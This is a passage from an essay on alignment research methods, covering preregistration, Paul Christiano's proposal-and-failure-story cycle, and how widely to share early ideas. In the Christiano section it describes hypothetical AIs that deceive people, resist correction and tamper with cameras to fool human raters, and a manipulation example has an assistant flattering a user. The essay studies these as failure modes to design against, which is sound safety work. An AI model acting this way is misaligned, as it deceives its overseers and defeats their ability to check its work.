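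One question asked what kind of goal the network had. Four readers who answered it disagreed enormously:

| Reader | One overall goal | Several goals, each active in some situations | Something weirder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | "depends on your definition" | 99% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| D | 80% | 15% | 5% |

Shard theory suggests the middle answer. Without the forecasts, all four readers could have felt that they had expected the results. Reader D, at least, would have had to explain why a network with several goals wasn't a surprise.

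The exercise also exposed a weakness in the wording of two of the team's questions. Both began "We will conclude that", and one continued with the claim that the network contained one part pursuing cheese and another pursuing the corner. Reader A replied "conclude what you want%". The complaint is fair, because a team that likes a theory can interpret the evidence in a way that leads to the predicted conclusion. Other questions left less room for interpretation. One was whether a linear probe, a simple kind of classifier, could find the cheese's position with more than 70% accuracy from activity halfway through the network.

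Another reader wanted Turner to add what he would predict if each assumption held and what he would predict if it didn't. Someone who knows only that a prediction failed can blame whichever assumption they care about least. The team might have written, for instance, that if the network has separate drives for the cheese and the corner, an edit should be able to halve its success at finding cheese while barely affecting how often it reaches the corner. If it has a single goal, no such edit should work. A failed edit would then count against separate drives in particular. Turner's later bet on steering vectors was more like this, because when he lost, he knew which belief to give up.

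### Christiano's cycle

The maze study had data, but Paul Christiano made a similar commitment for purely theoretical work in *My research methodology* (2021). He wants a training algorithm that can't produce an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. His method is to alternate between proposing an algorithm and trying to tell a plausible story in which it produces such an AI. One such story rules out a proposal, even if the events in it aren't likely.

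Christiano describes three rounds. In the first, an AI predicts what its cameras would show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI chooses plans whose videos they would rate highly. But an AI that understands the world better than the raters might find a plan that tampers with the cameras, so that the video looks good whatever is really happening.

The next proposal gives the raters AI assistants that point out consequences the raters have missed. This could fail if the main AI has learned facts that the assistants can't access, such as what a computer outside the cameras' view is doing. The third proposal therefore searches only for models of the world that people can understand with help. Christiano imagined that such a search might produce a model made entirely of simulated atoms, which would predict the videos perfectly without explicitly representing anything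 people care about.

That story was impossible, because a computer can't simulate in full detail a world that includes itself. Christiano then found a version that avoided this problem, in which the AI uses a model that is merely lower-level than the ones people are used to or, more realistically, one that is simpler but alien to them. So the third proposal needed more work too. An author using this method tests the criticisms as well as the proposals, while one defending a favourite algorithm would test only the unwelcome criticisms.

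Under these rules, Christiano makes progress by refuting his own proposals. A second "victory condition" is to combine the failure stories into an explanation of why no algorithm could work. Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, so a researcher using the method says from the start that every proposal may fail. ARC's contest on latent knowledge later opened much the same cycle of proposal and refutation to anyone.

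In the comments, Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is convincing enough to look for another algorithm. Shah recalled that in about 2016 people had raised a task that would be hard for iterated amplification, the best-known version of the second proposal. The task was to translate between two languages with helpers who each know only one. Shah thought the later story about inaccessible facts was mostly a clearer and more general form of this objection, and wondered what had changed.

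Christiano replied that it takes little for a story about how an algorithm might fail to count as plausible, since it does until someone shows that it isn't. Christiano could probably always tell some story about how iterated amplification might fail, but until mid-2017 it still seemed plausible that something like it would work without too many big changes. Christiano also saw no clear distinction between changing an algorithm a lot and replacing it.

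The cycle has a strict rule for judging a proposal but no rule for how long to keep repairing one. A researcher could follow it faithfully and still spend years finding and patching failures in one family of algorithms. That might be the right thing to do, but the method doesn't help the researcher decide.

### When there are no data to wait for

The main objection to preregistering alignment theory is that much of it involves no unseen data. A theorist can think through a test before promising to run it, and so can choose, perhaps without noticing, tests that the idea will pass. A psychologist studying 80 children can't do this, because she doesn't know how they will behave until she runs the study.

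Researchers doing conceptual work can still commit to several things in advance, and some of the earlier cases show why they should. One is a precise statement of the question, which makes it harder to answer an easier one by mistake. If Wentworth had begun by asking what a person standing a few feet from a gear can learn about its speed, readers would easily have seen that a theorem about infinite distances didn't answer it.

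Choosing test cases in advance makes the author try the idea on something concrete. Harms's formula went without a worked example for seventeen months. Comparing the scores of an obedient AI and several disobedient ones might have exposed the flaw, but only if somebody had thought to include an AI that behaves badly when people act on their real values. This is a good reason to have other people choose the cases. Having others choose them also partly answers the objection, because cases the author hasn't seen are a kind of unseen data.

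The author should also say what would count as failure, set a date for deciding whether to stop, and specify the consequence of missing the target. Wentworth missed his mid-2022 target for finding abstractions and still ended the year slightly more optimistic. He hadn't specified in his original plan how much a missed target should matter.

Here is what a full commitment might look like for an invented agenda on manipulation by AI assistants:

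> I'm posting this plan on 11 January 2027 to test whether one definition can separate manipulation from honest persuasion. My definition is that an assistant manipulates a user if the user would have chosen differently had they known why the assistant picked its words. Priya has written two sets of 12 short cases without seeing this definition. Three other people have labelled every case "manipulation" or "persuasion", and Priya has replaced any they disagreed on. I haven't seen the cases or the labels. On 1 February someone who doesn't know the labels will apply my definition to the first set. It passes if the results match at least 10 of the 12 labels. If it fails, I can revise it once and try again on the second set by 1 June. If it fails twice, I'll stop working on this agenda on 30 June and publish the cases it got wrong. Tomás, who doesn't work on the agenda, will decide whether I've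 earned an exception. I'll record any change to this plan here, with the date and my reason.

A definition no better than tossing a coin would match at least 10 of 12 labels about 2% of the time:

(66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 ≈ 0.019

Here 66, 12 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get exactly 10, 11 and 12 right, and 4,096 is the number of possible sets of answers. A definition that is right about nine cases in ten would pass 89% of the time. One that is right about three in four would pass only 39% of the time, or 63% if the author used both attempts without improving the definition. The author gets a second attempt so that bad luck or clumsy wording doesn't end a promising agenda. The author could set a lower bar for a very early idea if they set it before seeing the cases.

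Suppose an assistant flatters a user into booking a more expensive holiday, and the user finds out and says they would book it again. All three labellers called this manipulation, but by the author's definition it isn't, because the user wouldn't have chosen differently. The label is fixed, so the case counts as a miss for the definition. If the author wants to say that flattery a person enjoys isn't manipulation, which might be true, they have to argue publicly for changing the label instead of quietly adjusting what the word means.

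Passing the test would show only that the definition matches people's judgement on cases like Priya's. Showing that anyone could use it to train a safer assistant would take a separate test. Also, nobody can force the author to stop on 30 June.

Research on business decisions suggests which parts of this commitment matter most. The business school ESCP advises people to announce, before they start a project, the largest loss they will accept, but limits that people set for themselves may not hold. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* describes experiments in which senior executives tended to stick with failing products, and compares five aids meant to help them stop. Giving the executives better information or having them commit at launch to their own decision rules did little. Committing to a predetermined rule worked better, and bringing in a new person to make the decision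 worked slightly better still, though neither eliminated the bias.

The result comes from product launches and may not carry over to research agendas. If it does, Tomás matters more than the author's own deadline. A funder could set the rule instead of the author, for instance by using the same pass mark for every conceptual project it supports. The least useful rule would be an author's private resolution to stop if things aren't going well by summer.

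### Attachment to a method

People can also become attached to their methods. A researcher who has spent ten years learning to prove theorems, and whose colleagues admire theorems, may find it easier to give up any particular theorem than to admit that the problem needs experiments. Wentworth changed his mind about what goal to give an AI but kept studying abstraction. Publicly committing to a method could strengthen this attachment, because the author's reputation would then be tied to the method.

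*Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) distinguishes two errors that people make in changing conditions: following the rules too closely and straying too far from them. Committing to a method makes an author less likely to make the second error but more likely to make the first. In the forecasting tournament, people judged on process followed the recommended guidelines more diligently than those judged on accuracy, but their forecasts were worse.

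One safeguard is for authors to say how likely they think their method is to fail. Christiano suggested there might be a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted researchers to pursue theory and empirical work at the same time. Someone who has written down such an estimate can leave theory later without contradicting themselves. Setting a review date would strengthen this safeguard. For example, a researcher using Christiano's cycle could agree to review it after two years if it had produced neither a proposal that survived six months of attack nor a failure story that ruled out a whole new family of proposals.

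It also helps to let the author depart from the method, provided they record each change and the reason for it. In registered reports, authors can make small changes with an editor's approval, and the studies of preregistration suggest that failing to disclose changes is a bigger problem than making them.

Comparing a method with a rival on the same task is probably the best protection against committing to it too early, because the comparison shows what the author gives up by keeping it. Google DeepMind's team could see that sparse autoencoders were disappointing partly because a much simpler linear probe did the same job better. Researchers seldom compare conceptual methods this way, but two of them could spend three months on the same question, one proving theorems and the other building small experiments, and then ask someone who favours neither approach which of them had learned more.

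## When should a half-formed idea be shared, and with how many people?

An author who wants criticism of an unfinished idea can show it to a few careful readers or to many casual ones. A simple calculation with invented numbers helps compare the two.

Suppose a draft contains one serious flaw, and each of n readers has a chance q of finding it and telling the author, independently of the others. One reader misses it with probability 1 − q, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one reader catches it is therefore:

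1 − (1 − q)^n

If eight experts each have a 15% chance of noticing a flaw, there is a 73% chance that at least one of them will. With 400 casual readers who each have a 0.5% chance, that rises to 87%.

The author still has to act on the correction. If authors act on private corrections 90% of the time, showing the draft to the experts leads to a fix about 65% of the time. Publishing early does better only if authors act on public corrections more than about 76% of the time:

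(0.73 × 0.9) / 0.87 ≈ 0.76

With 100 casual readers, somebody catches the flaw 39% of the time, so early publication can't correct it more often than that, even if the author accepts every correction. Such an author would need at least 213 casual readers to do better than with the eight experts.

Page views overstate n because people who skip the equations can't find errors in them, and most readers of *CAST* seem to have skipped them. Authors can also raise q by adding a worked example, which for most authors is easier than doubling their audience. If the example doubled each casual reader's chance of catching the flaw to 1%, 100 readers would catch it 63% of the time, about as often as 200 readers without the example.

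### When readers share blind spots

The formula assumes that readers miss flaws independently of one another, but people who learned a subject from the same posts are likely to miss the same ones.

Suppose half of all flaws are invisible to everyone in a circle of eight experts, and each expert has a 30% chance of finding each of the remaining flaws. Each expert's average chance of finding a flaw is 15%. If those chances were independent and the same for every flaw, at least one expert would catch a given flaw 73% of the time, but here the figure is only 47%. Adding eight similar experts raises it to just under 50%, and no number of them can raise it above 50%. Replacing one of the original eight with an outsider who has a 15% chance of finding any flaw helps more, raising the figure from 47% to 54%.

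A large public audience can have the same problem. If the 400 casual readers all miss the same half of possible flaws, their chance of catching a flaw falls from 87% to 49%. So an author should consider where readers come from as well as how many there are.

### How a community can drop a good idea too soon

Sharing can also do harm when a good idea has unlucky first results. Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives the example of four medical researchers choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one. Each uses the treatment they think is better. They already understand the old treatment well, and using it teaches them nothing about the new one.

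The new treatment is better, but at first only C and D believe so, and both get mildly discouraging results. Each result had a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment were better and a 60% chance if it were worse.

| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better, before the trials | After seeing only their own results | After seeing everyone's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 33% | 18% |
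| B | 49% | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 41% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 56% | 46% |

All four reason correctly from the evidence they have, but once they share their results, none of them thinks the new treatment is better, even though it is. Nobody tries it again, so no new evidence can correct the mistake. This would happen 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If D hadn't heard about C's trial, D would have run another one.

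Zollman then simulated larger groups over many rounds. Each simulated scientist starts with a random belief about which of two methods is better and uses the one that seems better. Everyone knows that the old method works 50% of the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, they try their chosen method 1,000 times, then use the rules of probability to update their beliefs based on their own and their neighbours' results. A run ends when everyone has returned to the old method or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

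Groups whose members all saw each other's results settled fastest but were the most likely to settle on the worse method. Groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw only two neighbours' results, were slower but more reliable. An unlucky batch of results in a ring discourages only a few people, so someone else will probably keep testing the new method. Zollman also tested every possible network of six people and found that those with more connections tended to be less reliable.

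*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of settings. For groups of ten, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points if the new method worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. Larger groups also gained little from sharing less. With 100 scientists and the original 50.1%, the ring always found the better method and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

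Sharing less helped noticeably only when few people worked on a problem, each collected little data at a time, and the two methods were nearly equal. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that people should worry less about this effect in real communities, partly because nobody knows which communities resemble the model.

Alignment research may well be one of the difficult cases, because only a handful of people work on some agendas, evidence arrives slowly, and it is hard to tell which agenda is better. But researchers on a forum can also share arguments that explain why a result was misleading, which the scientists in Zollman's model can't do. The model gives an author a reason to gather a little more evidence before announcing a discouraging first result, but only a weak reason to keep results private for long.

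Stubbornness can protect a good idea in the same way. In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman found that groups also benefited when scientists started with more extreme beliefs, because some of them kept testing the unpopular method. An author who is slow to give up can therefore help the field, even if the idea will probably fail. However, Zollman's stubborn scientists still take full account of every result, and they can change their minds, though only after seeing a lot of evidence.

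### Copying and collaborating

Experiments with real people have produced conflicting results about how much contact is best. In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched for the best solution to a complex problem. Networks that spread information quickly did better, although earlier research had found that slower networks can do better on problems that need a lot of exploration.

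Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, found the opposite. They recruited 180 people with training in statistics and gave them problems such as predicting a company's weekly sales. Participants could include or leave out each of 14 variables, which allowed 16,384 possible models. In each of 15 rounds, they could adjust their own model or copy someone else's. Brackbill and Centola ran eight pairs of groups, and both groups in a pair had the same problem and starting points. In one group, everyone was connected to everyone else. In the other, each person saw only four neighbours' models.

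After the first round, the fully connected groups were ahead on average because their members had quickly copied the best early models. By the end, the sparsely connected group had won in all eight pairs. Four of the sparse groups found the best possible model, and none of the fully connected groups did.

The two experiments likely conflict in part because people used their contacts differently. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated groups and found that sparse networks did better when members copied the best performer they could see, while dense networks did better when members copied the most common solution. Mason and Watts's participants seem to have favoured popular solutions, whereas Brackbill and Centola showed theirs a leader board and encouraged them to improve their scores every round.

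People can also help each other without copying. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) simulates groups in which each person has a skill that reveals some improvements and not others. People could copy a neighbour's better solution, or collaborate by keeping their own and asking what improvements their neighbours could see to it. On complex problems, the best solutions found by groups that only copied were worse than those found by people working alone, while groups that mostly collaborated found better ones. Dense networks helped groups that collaborated and harmed groups that copied. When everyone was connected, groups that collaborated first and copied later did well on both their best and their average solutions.

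Forum users collaborate when they point out a missing assumption, and newcomers copy when they adopt an agenda because a respected author promotes it. If the simulations are a good guide, authors should ask for comments early but wait to seek followers. Some junior researchers seem to have joined the natural abstractions agenda before anyone had checked its mathematics, which is the kind of early copying that leads groups to settle on an idea too soon.

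### Time apart

People don't have to be in constant contact. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) asked people in groups of three to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map, giving each person 17 attempts per map. Members of some groups saw each other's routes after every attempt, some after every third attempt, and some never.

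| Contact with the other two people | Trials in which someone found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 |

The groups with occasional contact found the shortest route about as often as those with none, with no statistically significant difference between them. Their average route was about as good as that of the groups with constant contact, and better than that of the groups with none. Even the person with the best route in a group improved most when they saw the others' routes after a break in contact. A worse route might contain a good stretch that the leader had missed, and people working apart were more likely to have found different good stretches.

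Bernstein and colleagues then let people save their best route and reload it with one click. This raised the average quality, but people tried 20% to 29% fewer different routes. Groups with occasional contact lost their advantage, and all three kinds of group found the shortest route 38% to 39% of the time. A post may affect its author in the same way, because improving the existing version is easier than starting again. But players saved the routes for their own use, so a private draft could have this effect too.

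A route through 25 cities has a definite length, and the players saw how they were doing after each attempt. Research is slower and harder to score, so the experiment doesn't show whether an author should spend a week or three months away from the comments. But it suggests that an author who replies to every comment as it arrives may have too little time to think of something different.

### Several designs at once

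Readers of a serial post usually comment on one idea, which the author then revises for the next instalment. Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010), in *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy*, compared this approach with getting feedback on several versions at once. They asked 33 people, none of them professional designers, to make web advertisements for a design magazine. Everyone made five trial versions and a final one, with the same amount of time and feedback. The serial group got feedback after each trial version. The parallel group made three versions before getting feedback on all of them, then made two more and got feedback on those.

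| | Serial | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per million times the final ads appeared | 397.9 | 445.0 |
| Average rating by editors and advertising professionals, out of 50 | 21.7 | 24.4 |
| People who called the feedback helpful or intuitive | 6 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| People who took the feedback as negative | 8 of 17 | 0 of 16 |

The parallel group's ads were also more varied. Dow and colleagues suggest that people with only one design take criticism of it personally, while people with several can compare them and see what works. They also cite an earlier study in which people held back harsh comments when shown a single design but were more critical when shown several. If this carries over to research, showing alternatives together could make critics franker and authors less defensive.

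This was a small experiment that took each person about two and a half hours. A second advertisement takes ten minutes to make, while a second research agenda might take months. The serial group also received feedback five times instead of twice, and being judged repeatedly may have bothered them more than having only one design. *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design* gives some further support, reporting that people who worked on several prototypes in parallel produced more successful designs and felt less anxious. They seemed largely unaware of these benefits, so authors may not discover the method on their own.

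More feedback isn't always better, either. In a follow-up by Dow and colleagues, 30 people made ads after getting relevant criticism, randomly chosen criticism or none. The ads appeared almost equally often, and got 203 clicks after relevant criticism, 157 after random criticism and 179 after none. Experts rated the ads made after random criticism slightly higher than those made with none, so it isn't clear that irrelevant comments do harm. But the ads made after relevant criticism did best on both measures, and an author who attracts hundreds of readers may get many irrelevant comments.

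### The Polymath project

Mathematicians have shown that a large public group can make good use of very unfinished ideas. In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether many people could solve a mathematical problem together. As Nielsen recounts in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*, Gowers was interested in problems that don't naturally split into separate tasks. He asked people to share their ideas in short comments, even if the ideas were undeveloped or probably wrong, instead of going away for a month and coming back with ten pages.

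Gowers chose to look for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. The theorem is about something like noughts and crosses on a board with many dimensions. If a player fills any fixed share of the squares, however small, some of the filled squares must form a complete line once the board has enough dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved this in 1991, using very different methods. Gowers wanted a more elementary proof and hadn't been able to find one himself.

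Gowers declared success after about six weeks and nearly 1,000 comments, from people who ranged from schoolteachers to another winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The participants tracked their progress on blogs and a wiki, which Gowers and Nielsen compared to a shared working memory in an article quoted in Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009). The group published the proof under a shared pseudonym, D.H.J. Polymath. The work also led the mathematician Tim Austin to a different proof, according to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2009).

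The Polymath group was smaller than Gowers had hoped. Ball (2014), in *Strength in numbers*, points out that anyone could join but useful contributions required highly specialised knowledge, so most people couldn't have contributed much. In terms of the earlier calculation, Polymath had many readers with a high q, which few alignment posts are likely to have.

Later projects had mixed results. The best known began after Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of consecutive prime numbers are less than 70 million apart. One group refined Zhang's method and reduced this limit to 4,680. Another combined it with James Maynard's work and reduced the limit to 246, as ThatsMaths' *Massive Collaboration in Maths* (2019) explains. By 2019 there had been 16 formal projects, and SPP 2026, a German mathematics research programme, counted several as successes or significant contributions.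 The choice of problem seems to matter, and Scientific American's *Project Polymath* suggests that famous conjectures may be less suited to this kind of collaboration because experts have already explored the obvious dead ends.

Polymath differed from most alignment posts mainly in having a shared test of correctness. If someone suggested a false step, another mathematician could produce a counterexample, and whoever suggested it would usually have to agree. Everybody also knew what a finished proof would have to show. Readers of an alignment agenda may disagree about whether an objection is fatal, whether the agenda is making progress, and even what success would look like. Adding readers can then lengthen the argument without settling anything.

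Polymath's participants also had little to defend. Each suggestion was small, the group shared the credit, and nobody had hired staff to pursue a single comment. An alignment author who posts the first part of a named agenda has much more at stake. The nearest equivalent in alignment is ARC's contest on latent knowledge, where everyone agreed beforehand that one plausible counterexample would defeat a proposal. Other authors could adopt a similar approach by posting one lemma, definition or prediction at a time and saying what would refute it.

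### Sharing in stages

An author doesn't have to choose between experts and the public. Suppose the author in the first example shows the draft to eight experts and then publishes it for 400 casual readers, but acts on public corrections only half the time. The experts lead to a fix 65% of the time. They miss the flaw another 27% of the time, and public readers then lead to a fix in some of those cases:

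0.65 + (0.27 × 0.87 × 0.5) ≈ 0.77

Showing the draft to both groups beats showing it only to the experts (65%) or only to the public (43%). The gain depends on the two groups not sharing blind spots, and the extra step delays publication. A week with a review circle is probably worth the delay for an author who has one. Six months usually isn't, because the author may spend that time building on a mistake that a stranger would have noticed.

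Authors without expert friends will learn little by keeping a draft to themselves. They can post it once it includes one claim that a reader could disprove, with an example next to it. If a post is likely to get 20 readers, sending it to two people who know the relevant mathematics may help more than trying to get it onto the front page. Under the invented probabilities used earlier, those two people would catch the flaw 28% of the time, and the 20 readers about 10%.

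It also makes sense to publish rival versions together when they take little work to produce. If Harms had posted the power formula beside a version without the subtracted term and asked what kind of AI would score best on each, readers would have had a reason to look at the minus sign. Harms would also have had less reason to defend either formula, having proposed both.
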